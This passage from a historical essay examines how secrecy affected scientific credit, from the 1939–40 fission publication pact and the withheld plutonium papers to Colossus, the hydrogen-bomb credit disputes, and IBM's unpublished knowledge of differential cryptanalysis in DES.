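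Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, quickly backed the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold its results. A rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its future papers, as did others whom the organisers reached by letter and word of mouth. John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*, could put the organisers in touch with anyone else who submitted a paper on the subject. They still needed the French to agree.

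### Why Joliot's group refused

The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about work by Richard Roberts at the Carnegie Institution. Szilard cabled back that Roberts's result was harmless. Joliot answered that he favored publishing.

Szilard was right about Roberts, who had seen a few neutrons emerge seconds after fission because the fragments were radioactive. The French had found different neutrons, and Roberts's were too few to sustain a chain reaction. But on 16 March Science Service had described the French result as "a confirmation of" the one from Washington. Weart thinks the French very probably saw this release, which wrongly implied that they had been beaten to the discovery and also made the secret look as if it was already out. In their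 cable, the French mentioned only the leak.

Joliot explained his reasons more fully in a letter of 19 April, and said he had no others. Laboratories that Szilard had not contacted were working on the problem, and journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy fission might release. He accepted an agreement in principle, but thought it would have to cover every laboratory that could do the work. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of 1945, also wrote that Joliot refused because of a breach in the secrecy, apparently one letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined.

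The French team later recalled other motives. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. These beliefs were probably not the deciding motive, since he told Szilard he agreed with the idea of a pact, and French physicists stopped publishing on fission when war broke out that September.

The team also feared that others would eclipse them if they kept quiet. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Spencer Weart's Interview* (2018), Weart describes how Joliot and Curie had already lost two discoveries to others, having observed effects of the neutron and the positron without recognising either. When they found artificial radioactivity, which won them their Nobel Prize, Joliot danced around the room because this time they were not too late. The prize gave him some protection in 1939, but Halban and Kowarski had no such reputation.

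The French also had a financial reason for this fear. They wanted to develop industrial nuclear power and expected to have trouble paying for it if someone else published first. French physicists had struggled for funds throughout the Depression, and Joliot had nearly left research in 1930 because he could not find a teaching post. Szilard's scheme did not address this problem, because a date in an editor's files might satisfy other physicists but would be of little use in an appeal for public money.

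Finally, the French did not believe that everyone would comply. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and Fermi had told them in his letter only that they had competition. A request from Fermi or Bohr would have been more convincing. They also doubted that copies passing between four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands.

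The evidence for motives involving credit is later and weaker than the evidence for the leak. Some of it comes from Kowarski's 1967 testimony to an American board on patent compensation, where he had reason to emphasize who had been first. But if Joliot refused because he needed a grant, he could hardly have said so to Szilard, who was asking him to help prevent a German bomb.

The French probably refused mainly because they doubted that every other laboratory would keep quiet. Their other fears depended on this doubt, since nobody could have eclipsed them or taken their funding if all the laboratories had complied. They also thought that a bomb was many years away, if it could be built at all, whereas they might lose priority within weeks. Fear of losing credit probably made it easier to refuse, but the record does not show that it would have been enough by itself.

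### The April paper and its effects

On 7 April the French sent *Nature* their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, and the journal printed it on 22 April. The Columbia group had estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The French estimate was too high, since the true figure is about 2.5, but it persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect.

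In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and start experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off officially supported research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. It is less clear how long withholding the paper would have delayed this research. German physicists already understood why chain reactions mattered, and some would presumably have measured the neutrons themselves.

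Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia group told the *Physical Review* to go ahead with publication. Letters and cards to Szilard from Tate, the journal's editor, and Mitchell, its publications manager, show that waiting had delayed his paper by only two weeks, from the issue of 1 April to that of 15 April. Szilard had also sent Joliot a note on his results. Joliot replied that it was too late to cite the note in the *Nature* paper but promised to cite it in a general article.

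### Paying physicists not to publish

Szilard tried again that autumn. A letter from Albert Einstein had led President Roosevelt to appoint a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. On 26 October 1939 Szilard sent Briggs a memorandum, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, with a covering letter about the practical arrangements. He warned that some results might have to stay unpublished. He wrote that "refraining from publication means a sacrifice" for a young physicist who had not yet made a name, and that nobody should ask for it without offering compensation. He suggested supplementing the physicist's university salary, perhaps from a special fund.

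Szilard said he based this on his experience in March. Weart presumes that younger men at Columbia had objected to the delay. It would have hurt them more than Fermi, who already had a Nobel Prize. Extra pay would have made up for some of the immediate loss, but a young physicist looking for a post two years later would still have had no paper to show.

Another proposal in the same letter would have done more to protect younger physicists from having to compete for work on the strength of papers that nobody could read. Szilard wanted universities to release them from teaching for a year or two and then take them back, so that nobody would have to find them jobs later. He meant this as a way to staff the research without disrupting physics departments.

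The Briggs committee did almost nothing about secrecy. The only response Szilard got was at its meeting on 27 April 1940, when an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary on themselves.

### What they withheld in 1940

In February 1940 he had already sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on how to produce a chain reaction in uranium and carbon, and asked the journal not to print it until he gave permission. He later recalled that he also wanted to pressure the government by letting it know he would publish unless it took an interest and asked him not to.

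Madeline Mitchell, the publications manager, agreed to keep the manuscript in her office. The journal sent Szilard dated receipts, which proved when he had submitted it. In April Tate accepted the paper, though he wanted it shorter, so Szilard also had an editor's judgement that the work deserved publication. In May, at Briggs's request, Szilard asked for a further delay.

In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student and one of Fermi's closest collaborators on fission, to withhold his doctoral thesis. The thesis, on how uranium absorbs neutrons, was already in proof.

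Anderson and Fermi had also been measuring how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The kind of reactor they had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium. Carbon seemed the only practical choice, but it would work only if it absorbed hardly any neutrons. They found that it absorbed very few. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had ruled for publication a year earlier, asked Fermi to withhold the figure, and he did.

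German scientists later made their own measurements and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The Soviet and British programmes also neglected carbon at first, so the physicists had kept a useful figure from future allies as well.

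The most dangerous paper came from Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton. His *Letter to Leo Szilard* of 27 May 1940 enclosed a draft for the *Physical Review* about uranium-238, the common form of uranium. He argued that uranium-238 inside a reactor would absorb neutrons and change, step by step, into a new element, now called plutonium, that would itself undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb without realising it. He thought the idea was too speculative to do harm, but left that for others to judge.

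Szilard wrote back at once that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official effort to withhold papers was under way. Turner then asked the journal to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the element just before plutonium in Turner's sequence. They had not seen its connection to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

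### Breit's committee

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a better way to organise the secrecy. He had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, which set up a committee on publications and put him in charge of its work on uranium. On his own initiative, he asked the editors of scientific journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers.

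Breit also told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers later, in a book or some other form, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The dates would protect priority, as in Szilard's scheme. The acknowledgement was new, and would credit authors for withholding their work as well as for the science.

Within weeks the arrangement covered all American research on fission, still without any government participation. Unlike Szilard, who had needed every laboratory in several countries to cooperate, Breit needed only a fairly small number of American editors. Once they agreed, an American physicist had much less reason to fear that a colleague would publish first. The war had also changed people's minds. As the French army retreated, Ernest Lawrence, director of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed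 the plan six months earlier.

### The plutonium papers

In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg, McMillan, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl sent the *Physical Review* a report from Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with deuterium nuclei and produced neptunium, some of which seemed to decay into a new element with atomic number 94. In March Seaborg, Wahl and Kennedy submitted a second paper confirming the new element. The journal held both papers until after the war.

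APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) uses letters from the journal's archive to describe the release of the withheld papers. On 5 March 1946 Tate listed 18 withheld letters and articles and gave Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, a chance to stop their publication. Condon thought further delay would only hold up research, but he worried about what he called "spy scare hysteria" and told Tate to consult Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as chairman of the Manhattan Project's declassification committee.

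Tolman replied that such an article belonged to its author, and that neither the author nor the editor had a legal duty to consult anyone, although it would be prudent to ask the Army's declassification office in case the papers breached the Espionage Act. At GCHQ, by contrast, Williamson's managers could forbid him to publish. The authors had all told Tate that they were in favour of publication, and he believed that the letters contained nothing that Smyth's official account had not already indicated.

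Both plutonium papers appeared in the April 1946 issue with their original dates, a little over five years after submission. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The plutonium work was central to the award, but McMillan had also published the discovery of neptunium in 1940, so his credit did not depend entirely on the withheld papers.

### Why the credit survived

The journal kept an independent record of when the papers arrived, and it had no stake in whether Seaborg's group had found plutonium first. The delay was also short enough for the discoverers to benefit from a prize and a reputation. Ellis, by contrast, died before GCHQ acknowledged his work, and physicists who designed weapons after the war often waited decades for recognition.

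Colleagues also knew about the work. Breit's committee had let selected researchers read sensitive papers, and plutonium then became central to the Manhattan Project, which employed many of the people whose opinion counted most. When the papers came out, these readers already knew that the discovery was real and important, and the bombing of Nagasaki had shown this to everyone else.

Perhaps the greatest advantage was that nobody published the discovery of plutonium while the papers were withheld. Physicists in Britain and Germany were also working in secret. GCHQ's inventors, by contrast, came forward after Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group had received two decades of public recognition. A dated paper can show who was first, but it is much harder to change who gets credit for a discovery once people are used to associating it with someone else.

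A dated deposit protected only the text originally submitted, as Szilard found in 1946 when he sent the *Physical Review* a shortened version of his chain-reaction paper with some new notes. The editors objected to the revisions and offered to print only the text he had submitted in 1940. This was strict but sensible, because a date proves little if the author can improve the paper afterwards. The dated codes that security researchers now publish to fix the text of a report have the same limit.

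A few days after submitting the paper, Szilard noticed an error on page 21, rewrote the page and mailed himself a photocopy. It was postmarked 21 February 1940, so he could prove he had made the correction by then. In August 1946 Tate agreed to use the corrected page and allowed a few explanatory notes. But the Army had asked Szilard not to publish for the time being, and mentioned objections from the Patent Office. The delay became indefinite, and the paper ended up as a declassified government report instead of the journal article Szilard had been promised.

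### Turner and Anderson

In 1940 Turner's paper was a bold prediction about an element that nobody had made. By 1946 any reader would have known that the prediction was right, and that other people had made the element and used it in a bomb. The paper's original date could still prove his foresight, but he had lost six years in which other physicists might have tested his idea in public and cited him for it.

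Some of Turner's peers knew about his note. Szilard (1940) told Lawrence in July that it was being held back in the public interest, and understood that Turner had already raised the matter with Lawrence. Seaborg's group made plutonium at Berkeley the following winter, but that doesn't show they took the idea from Turner, and McMillan was already studying neptunium there. Chemists who isolate an element would normally get more credit than someone who predicts its properties, so secrecy explains only part of the difference between Turner's reputation and theirs. Secrecy also doesn't explain why Kennedy and Wahl, whose names were on both plutonium papers, did not share the Nobel Prize.

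Anderson was a young physicist who had not yet made a name, the kind of person Szilard had described in his letter to Briggs. Six months after that letter, Szilard asked him to withhold his thesis from publication, with no special fund to compensate him. His supervisor, Fermi, knew exactly what work Anderson had done, and Fermi's word would count for more with most physics departments than a printed thesis. A student with a less famous supervisor would have had only a set of proofs that he could not show anyone.

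## Colossus and the hydrogen bomb: credit after decades of classification

Tommy Flowers, the Post Office engineer whose team built Britain's Colossus codebreaking machines, had distinguished colleagues who knew what he had done. Fermi had been able to tell a physics department how good Herbert Anderson was, but official secrecy kept Flowers's colleagues quiet for about thirty years. The public did not learn for almost fifty years that the physicist Richard Garwin had designed the first hydrogen bomb.

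### What Colossus did

During the Second World War, the German army sent its highest-level messages by radio teleprinter, using a cipher attachment made by the Lorenz company. *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) describes how Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, attacked this cipher. The attachment had twelve wheels, each ringed with small pins that could be up or down, and the wheels turned as the operator typed. To read a message, the codebreakers needed to know the pattern of pins and each wheel's starting position.

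In late 1942 the mathematician Bill Tutte found a way to work out the wheels' starting positions by counting. Five of the wheels could start in about 22 million combinations, but Tutte's method began with only two of them, which had 41 and 31 positions and so 1,271 possible pairs. For each pair, the codebreakers compared the output of the two wheels with the whole message and counted how often they matched. The pair with the highest count was probably the right one, and similar runs then dealt with the other three wheels. The mathematics was easy, but nobody could go through several thousand characters 1,271 times by hand for every message.

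Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, ran the group that mechanised the counting. Its first machine, Heath Robinson, read two loops of paper tape side by side, one carrying the message and the other the wheel patterns. Flowers proposed generating the wheel patterns electronically, which removed the second tape and the need to keep the two in step. The first Colossus had about 1,600 valves (vacuum tubes) and read 5,000 characters a second, so it could try all 1,271 pairs on a 5,000-character message in about 21 minutes. Later models tested five positions on each pass.

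In *Colossus*, Copeland dated the first machine's installation to December 1943, but Flowers's diary records that it arrived at Bletchley on 18 January 1944 and finished its first job on 5 February. By March it was handling about 15 messages a day, compared with one for each Heath Robinson. It did not decrypt the messages itself; another section worked out the remaining wheels by hand, and separate machines then produced the German text. By the end of the war there were ten Colossi.

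### ENIAC and the title of first computer

In February 1946 the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania showed the press ENIAC, an electronic machine that its operators could set up for many kinds of calculation. Newspapers, and later textbooks, called it the first electronic computer, and the people who had worked on Colossus could not object because their work was secret.

The secrecy around Colossus lifted in stages. The University of Greenwich's *Thomas 'Tommy' Flowers MBE* dates its declassification to 1975. Brian Randell, a computer scientist, interviewed the participants while the files were still closed, circulated an account in 1976 and published a fuller one in 1980. The historian Thomas Haigh discussed the timing in *Tommy Flowers*, a 2025 thread on the SIGCIS mailing list for historians of computing. The history of computing was then just becoming a field of study, and historians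 were arguing about which computer came first. Presenting Colossus as a candidate was the obvious way to show that it mattered, but outsiders knew too little about the machine to judge whether it was one.

Haigh and Priestley now think Colossus was neither programmable nor a computer. They compare it to a configurable signal processor, a device that performs variations on one task. If they are right, ENIAC would have had a good claim to be the first programmable electronic computer even if Britain had announced Colossus in 1945. Flowers lost the narrower credit for showing, two years before ENIAC was unveiled, that well over a thousand valves could work together reliably.

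Colossus later benefited from the secrecy around American codebreaking machines, which was part of the reason it looked unique. Randell wrote that no American machine of the period matched its size or complexity. Haigh and Priestley point out that records declassified since then show this was wrong. An American army team had built a machine with more than 3,500 valves to attack Enigma, the other main German cipher, although it came too late to be useful. Colossus was still the most useful of these machines.

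### What Flowers received

The government made Flowers an MBE, a fairly junior honour, and gave him £1,000, which an obituary in The Independent called "rather meagre". According to Wikipedia's *Tommy Flowers*, the £1,000 did not cover what he had spent of his own money on equipment, and he shared most of it with his staff.

Haigh and Priestley's archival work contradicts the claim that Flowers used his own money to build Colossus. In February 1943 Churchill's chief military adviser authorised the Post Office to provide "every facility in the way of staff and materials" for mechanising the attack on the Lorenz cipher. On 1 March Newman wrote that Flowers's idea was "basically the right sort of approach", and wanted him to pursue it alongside the simpler machine. This conflicts with the popular story that Flowers built Colossus in defiance of sceptical managers at Bletchley. Flowers did have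 a bitter quarrel that year over electronics for the Enigma machines, and Haigh and Priestley think he later confused the two projects. No one could interview him openly until thirty years later, and the documents that might have corrected his account were still classified then.

The most famous story about Tommy Flowers's later life is best treated as a legend. In it, he asks the Bank of England for a loan to build another machine like Colossus. The bank refuses because it does not believe such a machine could work, and he cannot reply that he has already built several. The University of Greenwich and Wikipedia both repeat the story. Haigh calls it "utterly absurd", since the Bank of England is a central bank and does not make small business loans. It is also unclear who would have bought a codebreaking machine, and nobody appears to have produced a loan application or a letter of refusal.

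It also assumes that Flowers wanted to build computers, and Haigh found little sign of that. After the war, Flowers's group had a contract to build the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), which Alan Turing had designed, but backed out to work on telephone exchanges. Flowers was bitter about his career, but he blamed what he called his "downfall in the telephone industry" on his refusal to use a computer when everyone else said he should. Public credit for Colossus might have given his opinions more weight, but he would still have been on the losing side of that argument.

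### The mathematicians who moved on

Several of Bletchley's mathematicians later used what they had learned there in public careers. In June 1945 Newman proposed saving the counters and tape readers from the dismantled Colossi for computer research. He went on to lead a computing group at Manchester University, whose small experimental computer, nicknamed "Baby", ran its first program in 1948. Turing went to the National Physical Laboratory to design the ACE. I. J. Good, who had worked under Newman, later influenced open science, and Garwin credited him with the idea behind the Cooley–Tukey algorithm, a fast way of analysing signals that is still widely used.

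These men could not say what they had done in the war either. But the most valuable thing they learned was that large electronic machines worked, and they could use that knowledge without explaining how they got it. Newman had also been an established mathematician before the war, so a university had other reasons to hire him. Flowers's main achievement was a particular machine, and he could not show it to anyone.

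Copeland has argued that Turing, Newman and Flowers would quickly have adapted the Colossi for science if they had been free to, and that the internet might have arrived a decade earlier. This seems unlikely. Newman thought the machines were too closely tied to the Lorenz cipher to be of much further use, and wanted to keep only two whole. GCHQ tried to adapt these two to more general tasks, with mixed success.

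Flowers eventually received public honours. The University of Newcastle upon Tyne gave him an honorary doctorate in 1977, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Thomas H. (Tommy) Flowers*, and English Heritage has since put a plaque on his old research station. In the same exchange as Haigh, the historian James Sumner pointed out that Flowers has received about as many tributes as any other important British innovator, yet journalists keep rediscovering him as a forgotten hero.

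### Teller, Ulam and the classified evidence

The hydrogen bomb's existence was public and its two main claimants were famous, but outsiders lacked the evidence to determine which of them had the decisive idea.

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off fusion in a second fuel. Edward Teller, who in 1939 had helped Szilard press Fermi to delay his paper, had pursued the idea since 1942, but calculations kept showing that his design would fail. Chadwick (2026) writes in *The spark of the Super* that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed in February 1951 that the first explosion should strongly compress the fuel in a separate second stage. Teller added that radiation from the first stage could compress it. They wrote a joint report in March, and in April Teller and Frederic de Hoffmann worked out more of the theory. Chadwick, an associate director at Los Alamos, the laboratory where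 they worked, says the technical details are still classified.

The two men disliked each other, and Teller refused to sign the patent with Ulam. Teller's 1955 account in *Science*, "The Work of Many People", was fairly generous, but in his book *The Legacy of Hiroshima* he claimed sole responsibility for the idea of compressing the fuel. Ulam replied in March 1962 in a letter to Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, whose own plutonium papers had been withheld until after the war. The letter was secret, so the public could not read Ulam's reply to the book.

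The National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015) presents these documents with comments by Kenneth Ford, a physicist who worked on the bomb as a graduate student. In the letter, Ulam said the idea had come to him early in January 1951, though Ford thinks it was almost certainly February. In 1979 Teller said he had known the solution before 15 January, and probably in December 1950. The March report is later than all these dates, so it cannot confirm any of them. The version of the report that the government has released is mostly blank.

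For many years, outsiders could learn more about Ulam's and Teller's contributions from the report's title, which was never secret, than from its text. The title includes the phrase "Hydrodynamic Lenses and Radiation Mirrors", and Garwin has linked the first half to Ulam's proposal and the second to the option that Teller preferred.

Full declassification might not settle the argument, because colleagues who could read everything disagreed about it too. Chadwick collected their verdicts:

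| Colleague | Connection | Who deserved the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall Rosenbluth and Harris Mayer | Teller's former doctoral students | Teller, entirely |
| Bengt Carlson | Los Alamos colleague who invented a method for calculating how neutrons travel | Ulam, entirely |
| Norris Bradbury | Director of Los Alamos | Mostly Teller, with emphasis on group discussion |
| Carson Mark | Head of the theoretical division | Mostly Teller, with the same emphasis |
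| Hans Bethe | Senior consultant | Mostly Teller, with the same emphasis |

Chadwick's average of the opinions gave Teller 64 per cent of the credit and Ulam 36, each give or take 30. He added that no professional historian would be foolish enough to try this. The average does not tell us much, since it depends on whom he asked and what they thought they were judging. Someone who thinks the main step was compression in two stages will favour Ulam, while someone who also counts radiation and the later theory will favour Teller. Chadwick's longer paper, *The Teller–Ulam Innovation at 75*, found that each man became surer of his own importance as he aged. It proposed adding Fermi, de Hoffmann and Emil Konopinski to the name of the invention, some of whose ideas had appeared in an earlier paper by Konopinski.

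Outsiders have to take the word of cleared colleagues, who can at least argue from the documents. The general principle of the bomb is no longer much of a secret, and Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* traces how it reached the internet and children's textbooks. But when Ford submitted his memoir for review, the Department of Energy objected that it contained secret information. Ford said its technical content all came from public sources, and he published it anyway. A more cautious witness might have left out the details that supported his account.

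### Garwin's fifty years of obscurity

Garwin was 23 when he returned to Los Alamos in May 1951. He recalled in *How the Designer of the First Hydrogen Bomb Got the Gig* (Zorpette, 2024) that Teller wanted a small experiment that would convince the most sceptical physicists. Garwin could not make a small one convincing enough, so he designed a full-size device and wrote it up alone. He said he "published" the design in the laboratory's classified report library on 25 July 1951. The device, known as Mike, exploded in the Pacific on 1 November 1952 with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT.

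Richard Rhodes's standard history of the hydrogen bomb, published in 1995, had barely a page about Garwin. That August, Garwin wrote to Rhodes to correct an error and explain his own central role in the design. The public learned of his role only in 2001, when the *New York Times* obtained the transcript of a statement Teller had recorded in 1979 after a heart attack. Teller said in it that "that first design was made by Dick Garwin".

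Teller had a personal stake in how credit was assigned. In the same statement he gave Ulam no credit for the invention, and praising Garwin did not weaken his own claim to the idea. Garwin, in turn, told Zorpette that the idea was "really all Edward Teller". Chadwick credits Mark, Conrad Longmire, Rosenbluth, Garwin and Teller with designing Mike. Garwin's dated report is strong evidence that he produced a design, but outsiders cannot compare it with the finished device to see how much the others changed.

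The long silence did not hurt Garwin's career. He joined IBM in 1952, won the National Medal of Science and was elected to all three US national academies. He did plenty of work that he could talk about, and he knew the influential people who were aware of his classified work. Fermi told a lunch gathering at Los Alamos that Garwin was the only true genius he had ever met. Garwin then served on the President's Science Advisory Committee and on other panels that dealt with classified matters. Jerome Wiesner, a fellow government adviser, told him that "you can either accomplish something or get credit for it, but not both". Garwin did get credit, though mostly for work other than the hydrogen bomb.

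### Credit inside the weapons laboratories

The classified report library where Garwin put his design was part of a larger system. Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes how the American national laboratories built a classified community with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. Cleared scientists could present results, put their names on dated reports and sit on panels that judged other people's work, so they had, on a smaller scale, the same means of earning recognition as scientists doing open research.

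Classified work had a sizable potential audience. Galison (2004), in *Removing Knowledge*, counted about four million people in the United States with security clearances, compared with 500,000 college professors. But a clearance does not entitle its holder to read everything. At the weapons laboratories, scientists had to show a "need to know" to see top-secret material, so a designer's best work could be hidden even from cleared colleagues in the same building.

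The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson recalls in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* that he went to Livermore, California, in 1987 to study the scientists at its weapons laboratory. In a passage from his book *Nuclear Rites*, reproduced in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets*, he argued that secrecy set the scientists apart as a privileged but rather isolated elite and made them loyal to the group. Their reputation among colleagues presumably mattered more because hardly anyone else could judge their work. Some insiders are so loyal to the group that they deny individuals should get the credit. Sig Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, answered "Los Alamos" when Chadwick asked him who deserved most of the credit for the hydrogen bomb.

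Weapons designers can also list their tests as other scientists list their papers. According to the author biography in *Nuclear Weapons Technology 101*, Goodwin "authored five nuclear weapons tests" at Los Alamos and Livermore. A test is quite a good substitute for a paper, because the public knows that a bomb went off even if its design is secret, and colleagues can see whether the bomb performed as the designer predicted. Goodwin also won the Department of Energy's E. O. Lawrence Award for this work. The prize is public, so he can mention it to anyone, but a university physicist would still have to trust the department's judgement that the work was innovative.

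The Los Alamos Study Group also reproduces interviews from Debra Rosenthal's 1990 book about the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories. A young designer complained to her that nobody reviewed his group's work: "People can do very bad technical work here and nobody knows." He thought some of his colleagues mistook the physics of 1955 for the state of the art. If he was right, a good reputation inside the laboratory was weak evidence of good science, and an outside employer had reason to discount it.

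Scientists could not list classified projects on a public résumé, and some academics refused to send drafts of their papers to people doing secret research. One man told Rosenthal that "the longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave". Garwin could leave because he already had Fermi's backing and soon had results at IBM. A designer with ten years of secret reports and no published papers would have found it much harder to leave.

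### Acceptance and regret

Westwick concluded that American scientists accepted secrecy as a practical and patriotic response to the Cold War. Ford fits this description. He joined the project at 24, partly to follow his mentor and partly because he thought the world would be safer if the United States had the bomb before the Soviet Union. He never regretted joining, although he gave up all secret work in the 1960s because of the Vietnam War.

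Other scientists were less content. As early as 1950, *Physics Today* introduced *Secret science* (Manley, 1950), an article by a Los Alamos physicist, as a guide for those who "had to stand by helplessly" while officials decided whether to release their papers. Most of the scientists Rosenthal interviewed were sorry that their secret research had not advanced their disciplines. One physicist called classification "an abomination from a scientific standpoint". The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, chose these extracts and had no reason to pick contented scientists. But the complaints are specific, and scientists at both laboratories made them.

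This evidence does not really conflict with Westwick's, because people can accept a bargain at 24 and regret it at 50. The regrets also had different causes. Rosenthal's scientists minded being cut off from their field, whereas Garwin told NPR's *H-Bomb* (2001) that he regretted the creation of the bomb itself. Ulam came closest to a plain complaint about credit when he wrote to Seaborg that Teller was denying him his due for "my little role". Unlike most weapons scientists, Ulam had a rival who was telling the story in public. It is harder to tell how many others minded the lack of public credit, because those who cared most may never have taken the job, and some who came to care could no longer easily leave.

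## Company secrets at IBM and Guinness, and the patent rules

When Garwin moved to IBM in 1952, he could talk about most of his new work. Two decades later, an IBM team discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, designed a cipher to withstand it, and published the cipher without mentioning the attack. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute in Israel later discovered the attack independently, and it is now known by their name for it, differential cryptanalysis.

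### The cipher IBM published

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. A thief who tapped an unprotected line could copy the message telling a machine to pay out, then resend it until the machine was empty. Don Coppersmith, who worked on IBM's cipher, tells this story in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), where he lists ten developers at two IBM sites. The US National Bureau of Standards adopted the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The government published the whole algorithm, but IBM did not publish the reasons behind the design.

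DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. Each round mixes part of a secret 56-bit key into half of the block and passes the result through eight look-up tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The cipher's security depends heavily on these tables because the rest of it is simple enough to undo with algebra.

### How differential cryptanalysis works

The attacker chooses the positions where two messages differ, has both encrypted, then follows the difference through the cipher. Mixing in the key flips the same bits in both messages, so they still differ in the same places. The attacker therefore knows the difference going into a table without knowing the key.

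Take a small invented table that replaces three bits with three others:

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 101 | 011 | 000 | 110 | 111 | 100 | 010 | 001 |

Now fix the input difference at 001, where a 1 marks a position in which the two inputs differ. Four pairs of inputs differ in this way:

| Inputs | Outputs | Output difference |
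|---|---|---|
| 000 and 001 | 101 and 011 | 110 |
| 010 and 011 | 000 and 110 | 110 |
| 100 and 101 | 111 and 100 | 011 |
| 110 and 111 | 010 and 001 | 011 |

The output difference is 110 for two pairs and 011 for the other two. The other five possible differences never appear. An attacker who predicts 110 will be right half the time, compared with one time in seven if all the differences were equally likely.

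The output difference also reveals part of the key. Suppose the key is 101 and the attacker chooses the messages 110 and 111. Mixing in the key turns them into 011 and 010, which the table replaces with 110 and 000. The attacker sees an output difference of 110, which occurs only when the first bit entering the table is 0. Since both messages began with 1, the key must have flipped that bit, so the first bit of the key is 1.

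DES is much harder to attack because the attacker sees only the result of all 16 rounds. The attacker has to predict a chain of differences and try pairs of messages until one pair follows it. The chain's probability is roughly the product of the probabilities at each table, or S-box, it passes through, and IBM's designers set out to make that product very small. For any input difference to an S-box, they allowed at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs to give the same output difference. They also arranged the connections between rounds so that a difference would usually spread to several S-boxes.

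The best chain left to an attacker passes through three neighbouring tables in every second round. It survives each of these rounds with probability 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir found an attack that needs the chain for only 12 of the 16 rounds, so it must survive six times. The chance of that is about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴, and they estimated that their attack would take about that many chosen messages. This is fewer than the 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys, but an attacker can try keys on any computer, whereas the chosen messages must be encrypted by a machine that holds the secret key.

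### Why the attack stayed secret

IBM's designers knew the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". According to Coppersmith, explaining the design would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and would have weakened America's lead in cryptography. He wrote that the decision to say nothing followed discussions with the NSA, but he didn't say who made it. An article on DES distributed by SolarSPELL, a digital library, quotes accounts in which the NSA gave Walt Tuchman, one of the developers, a security clearance and helped IBM strengthen the S-boxes. The NSA also wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56.

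IBM kept this secret for reasons of national security. Disclosure would probably have served its commercial interests better, since many people suspected the company of hiding a trapdoor, a deliberate weakness that would let someone who knew about it read the messages. In 1976 Hellman, Merkle, Diffie and four colleagues worked out several of the design rules by studying the tables, but the attack that explained those rules remained unpublished for another 14 years.

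### Who published it and who gets the credit

Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Biham and Shamir began their own work that year. At a conference in 1989, Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES but did not reveal how it worked. In 1990 Sean Murphy published the method in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, and several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, they reported that they could break eight-round DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and DES with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. They later extended the attack to all 16 rounds.

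Rediscovery therefore took about 16 years, compared with less than six and a half for Ellis's idea at GCHQ. Yet the published S-boxes contained evidence of IBM's secret. They resisted the attack much better than randomly chosen tables would have, but nobody could notice this without knowing the attack.

Murphy would have a good claim to the credit if it strictly followed the date of publication. The SolarSPELL article instead credits Biham and Shamir with the "independent discovery and open publication" of the method. That seems fair, because they developed it into a general attack and used it on the world's best-known civilian cipher. Shamir had also demonstrated, before Murphy's paper appeared, that they had found something.

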